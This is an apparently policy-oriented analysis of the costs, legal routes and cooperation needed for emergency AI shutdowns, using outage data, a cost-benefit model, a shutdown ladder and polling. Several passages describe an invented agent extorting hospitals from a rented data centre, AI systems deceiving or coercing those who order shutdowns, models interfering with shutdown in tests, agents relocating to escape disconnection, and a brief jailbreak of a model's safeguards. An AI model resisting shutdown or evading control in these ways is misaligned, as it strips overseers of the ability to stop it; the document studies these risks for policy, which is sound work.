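In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *What we know 4 days after a software update* (Sottile, 2024) quoted an early estimate that the cost could top $1 billion. Parametrix, a firm that assesses cloud computing risks, then estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had lost $5.4 billion directly (Snider, 2024, *CrowdStrike Outage Drained $5.4 Billion From Fortune 500*). About a quarter of those companies were affected, losing an average of $43.6 million each. Parametrix's chief executive put the worldwide loss at around $15 billion (TweakTown,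 *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions*).

The CrowdStrike figures probably overstate the cost of a shutdown, because technicians had to repair the affected machines by hand. A developer that turns off a model on its own servers can turn it back on centrally.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) failed in October 2025, taking down many companies that rent its computers. The available estimate covers only insured losses. CyberCube, which models such risks for insurers, put these between $38 million and $581 million and thought the low end more likely, according to Insurance Age's *CyberCube estimates $38m to $581m insurance loss from AWS outage*. Parametrix had estimated that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of the CrowdStrike losses. If insurance covered the same share of the AWS losses, the total was between $190 million and $5.8 billion, a range too wide to be much use.

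Companies' own accounts of their losses are firmer, but each covers only one company. In *Our continued commitment to resilience and reliability*, Alaska Airlines said it expected to lose $50 million from a failure of its own computers in late October 2025 and an outage at a cloud provider around the same time. The two led to roughly 400 cancelled flights, so the expected loss was about $125,000 per cancelled flight.

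The Microsoft outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 is a better guide to AI, because it took away an online tool that people use for office work. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that the Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, put the loss at roughly $7 billion. According to the Spanish broadcaster Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft*, the outage affected 430 million users, but Anderson assumed that most were only inconvenienced, and that up to 26 million on Thursday and 51 million on Friday lost enough work to matter. Dividing $7 billion by those 77 million lost or disrupted days gives about $91 per person per day.

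Kovrr, another risk-modelling firm, estimated the losses at $16 billion by counting lost hours and productivity, according to Haber's Turkish report *Dünya bir haftada iki büyük dijital krizle sarsıldı!*. The higher figure is hard to believe if it treats most of the lost hours as lost output. Chicago Crusader's *Microsoft restores Outlook, Teams after daylong global outage* describes some workers telephoning their colleagues or walking over to their desks, and many presumably caught up the following week.

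On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also halted takeoffs across the United States. This case is closer to a kill switch than the others because officials chose to stop the system. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that faulty communications were giving air traffic controllers unreliable information and the Transportation Secretary called the stop a safety precaution.

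The stop lasted hours, but airlines cancelled 20,000 flights over four days, according to Mathews (2026), in *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion*. The FAA counted about 12,500 cancellations on the Friday alone, so more than a third came later, when planes and crews were in the wrong places. The Anderson Economic Group estimated the cost to passengers at more than $1.9 billion, after subtracting the cost of a normal week's delays and cancellations. That figure excludes the airlines' losses. The research firm Bernstein estimated that the four largest airlines lost $345 million in profit, within a range of $270 million to $430 million.

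Recovery from an AI shutdown could also be slow. Microsoft restored its services in stages and checked each one, which took longer but kept the system stable. A developer restoring a model after a scare would want to be at least as careful.

National internet shutdowns are deliberate too. Darrell West's *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (Brookings Institution, 2016) estimated that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries had cost an average of about $30 million each. West scaled each country's output by the length and reach of the shutdown and by the internet's share of the economy. Deloitte's *The Economic Impact of Disruptions to Internet Connectivity*, a 2016 report for Facebook, estimated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. At that rate, the United States, with about 340 million people, would lose roughly $800 million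 a day.

By comparison, Anderson estimated that the Microsoft outage and the ground stop in November together cost the United States $6.1 billion. If nearly all of the ground stop's $1.9 billion cost fell there, the Microsoft outage cost the country about $4.2 billion over two working days. That is more per day than Deloitte's estimate for losing the whole internet, even though losing the internet includes losing email. Higher prices and greater dependence on the internet since 2016 may explain part of the gap, but the methods also differ. Deloitte started from national output, and Anderson from people whose work stopped. The choice between these estimates for *U* therefore partly determines the conclusion.

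Suppose a widely used AI model has 300 million users and is shut down for two working days, and 5% of the users lose both days' work. At Anderson's $91 a day, a first estimate of the cost is about $2.7 billion. The 5% is a guess. It is somewhat lower than Anderson's 6% and 12% for email because most people have used email for longer and other companies offer similar models. If only 1% lose their work, the cost falls to about $550 million.

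### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with the Commerce Department's order. Mythos 5 was a version of Fable 5 with some safeguards removed and far fewer users. Fable 5 stayed unavailable for about 18 days, and the department and the company share responsibility for that. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but Anthropic had no way to obey it more narrowly.

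The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). The method let the model find certain software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is presumably the trusted partner in David Sacks's account of the dispute. Anthropic added a program that detects requests linked to the method and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) that the department then lifted its controls and access began to return on 1 July.

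Anthropic's statement on the suspension does not estimate customers' losses. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how firms that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find every call to it in their software, then disable or reroute those calls. A firm whose software automatically adopted the newest model might have been depending on Fable 5 without anyone having chosen it.

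The total cost was probably modest for such a long outage. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few firms could have come to rely on it, and Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept working. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access. If 200 million had access and one in a hundred of them lost two days' work switching to something else, the cost at Anderson's rate would be about $360 million. If one in a thousand did, it would be $36 million. The same suspension a year after launch, with no older model to fall back on, might have cost many times more.

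Anthropic says its new program blocks the reported method in more than 99% of tests. The program did not exist on 12 June, so everyone went without the model for 18 days. If it had existed, the company could have offered the government a remedy that inconvenienced almost nobody.

### When the benefits exceed the costs

The following numbers are invented, apart from *U*, which comes from the estimate for a widely used model. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an emergency that would do $100 billion of damage, and that a shutdown would prevent 30% of it. The expected benefit is 0.02 × $100 billion × 0.3, or $600 million a year. Suppose also that the mechanism costs $20 million a year to build and $80 million a year to keep ready. If people use it once every ten years and each use costs $3 billion, using it adds $300 million a year. The total cost is $400 million a year, which is less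 than the expected benefit, so the mechanism is worth having on these numbers.

The table changes one number at a time, in millions of dollars a year.

| Change | Benefit | Cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | +200 |
| Building costs twice as much | 600 | 420 | +180 |
| Readiness costs twice as much | 600 | 480 | +120 |
| One use every five years | 600 | 700 | −100 |
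| A shutdown prevents 15% of the damage | 300 | 400 | −100 |
| Each use costs $0.3 billion | 600 | 130 | +470 |

Among the costs, the cost of use, *f* × *U*, affects the result most. Doubling the building cost hardly changes the result, but doubling the number of uses makes the mechanism a net loss. With these numbers, the mechanism is not worthwhile if people use it more than about once every six years. Since real emergencies come only once in 50 years on average, most of those uses would be false alarms.

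Readiness could decide the result instead if customers spent heavily on fallback systems, which the $80 million leaves out. If the prospect of a shutdown made them spend an extra $1 billion a year on these systems, costs would exceed benefits by $800 million, unless the systems also made each shutdown much cheaper or saved money in ordinary outages.

Officials can use the same numbers to work out how sure they should be before ordering a shutdown. By then the money for building the mechanism and keeping it ready has already been spent, so a shutdown is worth ordering if the chance that the emergency is real, multiplied by the damage the shutdown would prevent, exceeds *U*. A shutdown that prevents $30 billion of damage and costs $3 billion is worth ordering at any chance above 10%. The policy would still be right if up to nine in ten shutdowns turned out to be unnecessary, though an official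 would probably lose their job after two or three unnecessary shutdowns.

If the emergency threatens only $5 billion of damage, a shutdown would prevent $1.5 billion of it but cost $3 billion, so it wouldn't be worth ordering even if officials were certain the emergency was real. Many of the incidents that companies report may be this size or smaller, and they need a narrower shutdown.

A company can tolerate frequent false alarms when each one is cheap. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule led responders to pause two agents a day needlessly, at a cost of $10,000 each, the company would lose about $7 million a year. It could not tolerate such frequent false alarms from a switch that turned off every customer.

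Supporters of a mandate often have much larger disasters in mind, and a large enough *L* justifies almost any mechanism. If a $10 trillion disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a switch that prevents a tenth of the damage is worth $1 billion a year. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate *p* for an event that has never happened. The share prevented, *s*, may also be smallest in the worst cases, because a system that can do that much damage may be able to evade the switch. The switch also has no effect if nobody presses it in time, as in July's attack on Hugging Face.

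### The fine and the revenue

A developer deciding whether to obey an order would do a different calculation. In September, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, which projects the current rate of sales over a whole year, was close to $70 billion. If that is right, the company takes in about $190 million a day. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order under H.R. 9917 is $20 million a day, roughly a tenth as much, so OpenAI might appear better off ignoring the order and paying the fine.

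The developer would lose less revenue than this by obeying. An order might cover only one model, and customers could keep using the company's others, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Subscribers have usually paid for the month already, and not all of those who wanted refunds would ask for them. Antena 3 reports that Anderson estimated Microsoft might owe about €726 million for each day of its outage, and expected that some of those affected would never claim it. Some customers would do their work a few days later. The developer would also save part of what it spends on running the model, although it would still pay for chips and buildings.

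Suppose the model brings in half of the $190 million, and 70% of this revenue continues during a shutdown because customers have already paid or accept an older model. If the company also saves running costs equal to a third of the lost revenue, it would lose $19 million a day by obeying, slightly less than the maximum fine. A long shutdown would be more expensive, because subscriptions run out and customers who have moved to a competitor may stay there.

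The maximum fine is also the same for every company, so it burdens the largest least. At $20 million a day, it comes to $7.3 billion a year, and a company that earns less than that from its AI would lose more by paying it than by giving up all its AI revenue. For a company that just meets the bill's $500 million threshold, the fine would be almost fifteen times its daily revenue. OpenAI's revenue, on the reported figure, is nearly ten times the maximum fine. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would burden both companies equally.

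OpenAI would have other reasons to obey, which don't depend on the $20 million. The government could ask a court to enforce the order, and a company that defied an order and kept a dangerous model running would be in a poor position when the model's victims sued.

### Who pays, and how to lower the bill

The people who pay for a shutdown mostly aren't the ones who benefit from it. The developer pays for the mechanism and loses some revenue. Its customers pay for their own fallback systems and bear most of the cost of each shutdown. A shutdown benefits the people the system would have harmed, who may never have used the system or heard of it.

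*U* should measure the combined loss to everyone, which is the work that doesn't get done plus the trouble of finding another way to do it. It should not simply add the developer's lost revenue to the customers' losses, because a refund moves money from the developer to its customers, and a sale the developer loses to a competitor is revenue for that competitor.

Small firms may suffer most relative to their size. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that large companies have more money to spend on a wide range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few.

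#### Graduated response

A graduated response lowers *U* but usually prevents less damage. In the same $100 billion emergency, suppose that disabling one capability of the model would cost $100 million and prevent 15% of the damage. That step is worth taking if there is more than about a 0.7% chance that the emergency is real. Officials could therefore act on a suspicion far too weak to justify a full shutdown.

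With the smaller step available, a full shutdown needs stronger evidence than before. It would prevent only an extra $15 billion of damage, for an extra $2.9 billion, so it is worth ordering at once only if the chance of that damage is above about 19%. Officials would therefore intervene earlier and turn everything off less often. This is the best economic argument for making graduated steps compulsory in H.R. 9917, under which the Secretary would only have to consider them.

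Narrow steps, such as shutting down only the machines that run a dangerous system, depend on preparation. A-Team Insight notes that trading systems, settlement and market data may share a data centre, so officials who don't know which machines run the dangerous system may have to choose between leaving it on and interrupting all of these services. Spending on preparation can therefore reduce the cost of a shutdown.

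#### Fallback systems

If a shutdown happened once every ten years and fallback systems cut its cost from $3 billion to $1 billion, they would save an average of $200 million a year. Customers as a group shouldn't spend more than that on fallback systems for shutdowns alone, but they can reasonably spend more in total because the same systems help when a provider has an accident. Accidents are becoming common, and Patrick Anderson told CBS News that 2026 had seen more such disruptions than any year since the blackout of 2003.

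A fallback can fail when everybody turns to it at once. In the Microsoft outage, traffic from servers that stopped responding moved to the others, which then failed too, until more than 80% were unresponsive. The same could happen with AI models. If a model that handles 40% of the world's requests shuts down, the rest need two-thirds more capacity to replace it. Nobody keeps that much expensive computing capacity idle, so the remaining providers would have to slow service for everyone or turn some users away. Hospitals would want assurance beforehand that they would not lose service.

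#### Insurance

Insurance moves the loss from customers to insurers, who can spread it over many years. As Anderson said of the Microsoft outage, insurance doesn't reduce the total loss. So far insurers have taken on only a small part of such losses. Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Sự cố Microsoft 365* says CyberCube expected insurers to pay less than $100 million for the Microsoft outage, with a ceiling of $350 million, while Kovrr thought they might pay $700 million. The highest of these figures is a tenth of Anderson's $7 billion.

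Several conditions keep insurance payments low. Some policies cover only malicious attacks. Others pay nothing for the first four hours of an outage, or for the first 12 or more if the customer is large (Infobae, *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída*, 2026). Customers also have to prove that they lost income rather than just receiving it late. A government order is neither an attack nor a technical fault, so the usual policy may cover a kill-switch shutdown even less well than it covered Microsoft's outage.

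Insurers could sell policies that cover shutdowns, but they would face what Business Today's *One cyberattack, thousands of claims* (2026) calls accumulation risk. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so the premiums of many owners pay for the few who have a fire. If an insurer's customers all depend on the same model, one shutdown order would produce claims from all of them on the same day. The insurer would have to limit its payments or charge high premiums.

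#### Compensation

Customers can't expect much compensation from the provider either. A financial adviser quoted in Cuthbertson's *Microsoft outage is ‘one of the most economically damaging in history’* thought most businesses would recover little more than service credits from Microsoft. Parametrix's chief executive said in 2024 that CrowdStrike could not accept unlimited liability for all its clients' losses, and a developer whose model went into thousands of products would presumably say the same.

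Compensation rules would affect decisions to shut down as well as who pays. If the government had to pay for its false alarms, officials would be more careful about ordering a shutdown, and perhaps too slow. Making the developer pay would be worse if it had to compensate customers whenever it stopped a model but could escape paying for damage when it left one running, because it would then have another reason not to stop.

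A fund financed by a levy on the largest developers would avoid some of this, because a developer would owe the same amount whether or not it stopped its model. In the example, using the mechanism costs an average of $300 million a year. That is about 0.4% of OpenAI's reported revenue, and OpenAI's share would be smaller if several companies contributed. The fund would still need a rule for deciding who had suffered a real loss, so that it did not pay 430 million people for minor disruption on one Friday.

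## Whose cooperation a shutdown needs inside one country

A shutdown order may have to pass through a developer, the firm that runs the agent, a data centre, several internet companies and an electricity utility. Any of them can refuse, fail or act too late, even if the shutdown mechanism has been paid for.

In a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps. The last, cutting off the electricity, is the least precise and most expensive, so it matters only if the earlier ones fail.

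| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the firm running the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
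| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | Officials miss one connection, or lack a suitable legal power |
| 6. Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The ladder applies to models in use, not in training. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the buildings that could house a runaway agent are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those where developers train models.

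### An agent in a rented data centre

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model whose weights are not public, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in a colocation centre, a building whose owner rents out space, power and network connections. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments from them, but the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

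The developer's licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines it runs on. The firm could stop the agent but doesn't know it should. The owner of the building could disconnect the machines but has no reason to suspect a tenant who pays rent.

H.R. 9917 might not help here. The firm probably earns too little from the technology to be a covered entity, and the building's owner only rents out space. The developer may well be covered, but it couldn't carry out an order because it has given up the means of stopping this copy. This supports the report's criticism that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

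The case is deliberately moderate. If an AI system threatened the whole country, officials might act first and deal with the law later. But if an official asks a building's owner to cut off a paying customer because of break-ins at distant hospitals, the owner will probably want to see a legal order.

### Agreeing that there is an emergency

The other steps can back each other up, but all of them depend on detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steps 2 to 5 each fail one time in five, independently, and that any one of them would stop the agent. All four would fail in about one emergency in 600. But if there is also a 5% chance that nobody notices the problem in time, the shutdown would fail in about one emergency in 20.

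The later steps may also fail together. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system might deceive, persuade or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry it out. In tests that Gruetzemacher cites, AI models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down.

People who notice something wrong still have to agree on what it is. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that policymakers have no shared understanding of "loss of control" that they could act on, even though the term now appears in a California law, SB 53, and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer that wants to keep its model running can use that uncertainty to argue that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

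A scale of warning signs would shorten such arguments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes one. Level 3 means several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern. The signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures no longer work. A shutdown ordered at Level 5 would probably fail, so the government has to order it earlier. The agent in the rented data centre would show signs of Level 4 as soon as somebody traced the hospital break-ins to it.

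Tracing them is hard because each hospital sees only the intruder in its own network, and may not know that it is an AI agent or that hundreds of other organisations have the same one. An office that collected reports from all these organisations could recognise the pattern sooner than any single victim, and perhaps sooner than the firm running the agent.

### Copies the developer can't reach

A developer that runs every copy of a model can shut it down without anyone else's cooperation. It can lose that ability if it lets a customer run the model privately in a rented data centre, or if somebody steals the weights. A developer that releases the weights publicly gives up control of the copies on purpose.

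The developer has no complete list of the downloaded copies of its model and no way to send them a command. It can delete the original file, but this only makes new downloads harder, because other people may have reposted the weights. Users can also retrain the model, so a copy that causes an emergency may behave in ways its developer never saw.

Some of these copies can still be stopped. Large models need expensive computers, so many users run them on rented servers, which the company that owns them can switch off. A small model may run on a personal computer, where only the computer's owner can easily stop it. Publishing the weights moves the power to stop a model from one developer to everyone who owns a machine running it.

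How many of these owners have to cooperate depends on what went wrong. If a criminal gives one copy of the model a harmful task, officials only need to find the owner of the machine running that copy, and an order could easily stop the emergency. If the fault is in the model itself, every copy might do the same thing, so officials need to reach all the owners, and an order has almost no chance of stopping the emergency completely.

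A developer could keep more control over private copies by licensing them only to customers who let it disable the software remotely. But many customers want a private copy so that no outsider can interfere with it, and a dishonest customer who has the weights could run them with other software. This requirement would help most with customers like the firm in the example, whose only fault is not noticing what its agent is doing.

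### The building and its connections

If the developer can't stop the agent, the data centre's operator may be able to. Its staff can disconnect the developer's machines and leave the other tenants running, provided they know which machines to disconnect.

Like a developer, the operator would bear little of the damage from leaving the agent running, and it may have to pay for breach of contract if it disconnects an innocent tenant. Congress could protect operators from lawsuits when they follow an official order in good faith. This would cost the government little and remove operators' most legitimate reason for refusing.

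If an operator refused to shut down its computers, officials would need a court order. Colgan and colleagues think this is the realistic route when private firms won't act, but expect it to take time. American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order quickly, sometimes without hearing the other side. Before requesting one, government lawyers have to work out whom to name, which law to rely on, and where the machines are.

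In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut allowed the Justice Department to replace the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and to send infected machines in the United States a command that stopped the harmful software. This precedent is encouraging because the owners of the infected machines didn't have to do anything. But investigators had already located the servers and understood the commands, and they might not have that knowledge in a new emergency.

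Officials could instead try to cut the building off from the internet. A data centre usually buys connections from several carriers so that one broken cable doesn't interrupt its tenants' business. An agent needs only one of these connections to stay online. If there are four carriers and each has a 90% chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all four do is about 66%. With ten carriers, it is about 35%.

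Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers for this step ill-suited, untested, or both. One example is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the President close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. It would be an odd basis for disconnecting a cybersecurity firm that has lost control of its software, and a carrier's lawyers could delay the disconnection for hours by objecting to its use.

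### What happens when a data centre loses the grid

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut off electricity could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, on-site backup power, and several uncertainties about the law and about which institution should act. Backup power is the easiest to observe, because large data centres have switched to it several times recently.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the power grid, describes the first of these events in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. On 10 July 2024 a protective device failed on a high-voltage line, and automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line. This caused six voltage drops within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

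Data centres can't tolerate even short voltage drops, so batteries or spinning flywheels take over immediately and supply the computers until a generator starts. At some centres, if three drops occur within a minute, the controls move the whole load to backup power and leave it there until somebody switches it back by hand. In one incident, about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, of which about 1,260 megawatts left at the third drop and did not return for hours.

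A larger event followed in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure knocked out a power line at 7:56 a.m. According to PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., nearly 3,000 megawatts of data centre demand switched to backup power. The fall in demand raised the grid voltage, which caused a second group of data centres to switch too. Total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or 4%.

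The local utility, Dominion Energy, had not cut anyone off. Its spokesperson said that the data centres' own controls had moved them to backup power, according to The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (2026). These events show that a cut in grid power would probably not stop the computers at once, and that some centres can run on backup for hours. They did not test how long a centre would last if a utility refused to reconnect it, which depends mainly on how much fuel it has and whether anyone will deliver more.

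Without the operator's help, cutting grid power to a data centre usually leaves the computers running on backup generators until the fuel runs out. Stopping them sooner requires turning off the generators too. The operator is best placed to do that, but an operator willing to turn off the generators could simply turn off the servers. Cutting grid power could still be useful if every other step has failed, or if a site has little backup power.

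New data centres may not use the grid at all. Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt data centre in West Texas with its own gas power plant, and Microsoft is developing one of about 2 gigawatts nearby (Pomerantz, 2026, *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*). A utility can't disconnect a building it doesn't supply, so officials would need the company to shut down its power plant or the pipeline operator to stop the gas.

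#### The effect on everyone else's electricity

A utility also has to think about its other customers. Power plants must produce about as much electricity as people are using. When a large user suddenly stops drawing power, supply briefly exceeds demand, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. NERC notes that engineers have traditionally planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not of so much demand.

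Neither event caused serious trouble. In 2024 the frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.047 and returned to normal in about four minutes, though operators had to switch off some equipment to lower the voltage. In 2026 PJM reduced the output of power plants and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. Shutting down one rented data centre in an orderly way should therefore be manageable. Cutting off all of a region's data centres at once would be riskier, because losing them can cause others to disconnect from the grid, as happened in July.

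Reconnecting the computers also needs planning. If several thousand megawatts of demand came back at once, power plants might not increase their output quickly enough. NERC recommends that grid operators agree with large users on how fast those users may reconnect. An official who orders a shutdown should expect the grid operator to have a say in when it ends.

Accidental disconnections of data centres from the grid are getting larger. PJM estimates that one in February 2025 involved about 1,500 megawatts, though NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate electricity system, ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres. The first set is due by 31 December, and rules on staying connected through minor disturbances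 should follow in 2027. They would make accidental disconnections less likely, but they are not meant to make a deliberate shutdown easier. Regulators could use the same process to find out who can turn off each site's backup power and how to reach them.

### Why officials can't lawfully cut the power in time

The legal problem is bigger than the technical one, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), an article about the Brown report. American electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away.

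Utilities disconnect customers for reasons such as unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, and they cut off whole neighbourhoods when the grid runs short of power. None of these reasons applies to a runaway agent if its owner pays the bill, the wiring is safe and the grid has enough power. The Energy Secretary has emergency powers under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, but Congress wrote that section mainly to let the government order companies to generate and deliver electricity, whereas officials would need them to cut it off.

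A shutdown works only if authorities can detect the agent, get a court order and carry it out before the agent re-establishes itself elsewhere, such as in another data centre. If detection takes six hours, the order twelve and the disconnection two, the shutdown will work only if the agent needs more than 20 hours to move. Preparing the legal papers in advance might cut the twelve hours to three, and the total to eleven. Colgan and colleagues concede that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and disconnection is unlikely to work against those.

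Governments could settle part of the legal question before a data centre opens. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* proposes that cities approve a data centre's energy supply only if they keep the right to reduce or temporarily cut it in an emergency. The aim is to protect residents' electricity during events such as heatwaves. A city might need the utility or the state's utility commission to cooperate. A similar condition could cover AI emergencies, so that officials would not have to find a legal basis for a shutdown during the emergency itself.

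A condition written for an AI emergency would have to cover the data centre's diesel generators as well as its grid supply, because the computers themselves have to stop. In a heatwave, the city only needs the data centre to stop drawing power from the grid, and the computers can keep running on diesel.

### Preparing the people who would have to act

Gruetzemacher finds that research on loss of control deals almost exclusively with preventing it, so governments have little guidance once prevention fails. RAND's 2025 study of loss-of-control emergencies recommends that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and adopt secure-by-design principles, building protections into systems from the start.

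Both recommendations matter for the steps on the ladder. A firm can at least cancel its agents' accounts quickly if it issues them all from one central list, but if every department creates its own, the firm must first find them. Safety culture matters most for whoever is on duty overnight. A technician who expects to be fired for disconnecting a customer needlessly will call a manager, who may call a lawyer, and the agent will keep running in the meantime.

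Still, these recommendations are broad, and a company could claim to have followed them without knowing whom to call. Officials could test readiness better by picking a data centre at random, calling it at night with a simulated order, and timing how long staff take to disconnect one test server. The call would also show how staff decide whether a caller is really from the government. This would cost much less than interrupting a service that customers use.

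China has done some of the administrative work. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. This classification should make it clearer which officials take charge, but a written guide does not show that they could stop an agent quickly.

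### One willing party or many

Shutting down the model requires only the developer's cooperation if the developer runs every copy. Shutting down the facility also requires only one party's cooperation if the agent runs in a single building. In either case that party can refuse, and the companies' voluntary pauses in 2026 do not settle whether a developer would give up revenue in an emergency. One person anywhere can be the first to notice a problem, but that person then has to convince somebody who can act.

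Once an agent has broken into other organisations, cancelling its credentials requires many parties to act. In the example of the rented data centre, suppose the agent has got into 300 organisations and each has a 99% chance of removing it within a day. The chance that all 300 succeed is only about 5%. But on average 297 would succeed, so cancelling credentials is worth doing even though it will probably be incomplete.

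Disconnecting the network also requires many parties to cooperate, and partial success is worth much less. If nine out of ten carriers block the building's traffic, the agent can still reach the whole internet through the tenth.

To cut a data centre's grid power, the utility needs an order from somebody with the legal authority to give it, and the grid operator may have to adjust the output of power plants. The data centre's operator then has to turn off the backup generators, or its fuel suppliers have to stop delivering. If the site produces its own electricity, the utility has no part in the shutdown.

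## Whether users would accept the inconvenience

A developer can turn off a model without asking its users. But users who lose a service can complain until the company restores it, press Congress to repeal the rule that interrupted them, or find a way around the shutdown. Polls are a poor guide to whether users would do any of these things.

### What people tell pollsters

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite a survey in which 86% of voters wanted a way to shut AI down. Those voters agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," while 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). The statement does not mention any expense or the possibility that respondents might lose a service they use.

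The institute also gave respondents no argument against the switch. For several other proposals in the same survey, it presented arguments for and against, and support was lower, at 59% for government safety testing and 65% for a formal safety review. The proposals differ, so the missing counter-argument may explain only part of the gap.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, recruited through opt-in online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Support was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans, but 74% among voters under 35. Younger adults tend to use chatbots more, so the people who would be most inconvenienced may have been the least supportive. The survey ended on 11 June, the day before the suspension of Fable 5, so respondents had not yet seen a government order cut off everyone's access to a public model.

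Answers in the same survey also depended on the alternative offered. 57% of voters preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban when the alternative included safety rules. Support for a full shutdown might also fall if pollsters offered a narrower step as an alternative.

For the Politico poll, the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together they make up the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The poll included no question about kill switches.

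Public First then asked what should happen to AI development. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, paraphrases the two options. One was that AI is already advanced enough and further improvement should pause to reduce the risks. The other was to keep working on more powerful models because they could bring humanity great benefits. In the United States, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. The margin of error was 2.2 points. Support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51% across the six countries surveyed.

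A pause of this kind would let people keep every model they already use, whereas an emergency shutdown would take one away, so a voter could consistently want the pause and still be furious about the shutdown. Some of the support for the pause is also conditional. Trump voters favoured it by only 44% to 40%, and Irtafax reports that nearly half of them thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

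Other polls this autumn found similar worry without testing what people would give up:

- About eight in ten adults told The Associated Press-NORC Center that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many said the same of protecting the country's workforce. A shutdown could set these two aims against each other, since it would stop some people from working.
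- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% called slowing AI development a good thing and 13% a bad thing, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports.
- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.
- The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

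Worry about AI doesn't always affect how people vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June said human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. The survey took place before the summer's break-ins, and the 6% figure may have risen since. But legislators may give more weight to a few thousand angry customers who contact them than to millions of mildly supportive voters.

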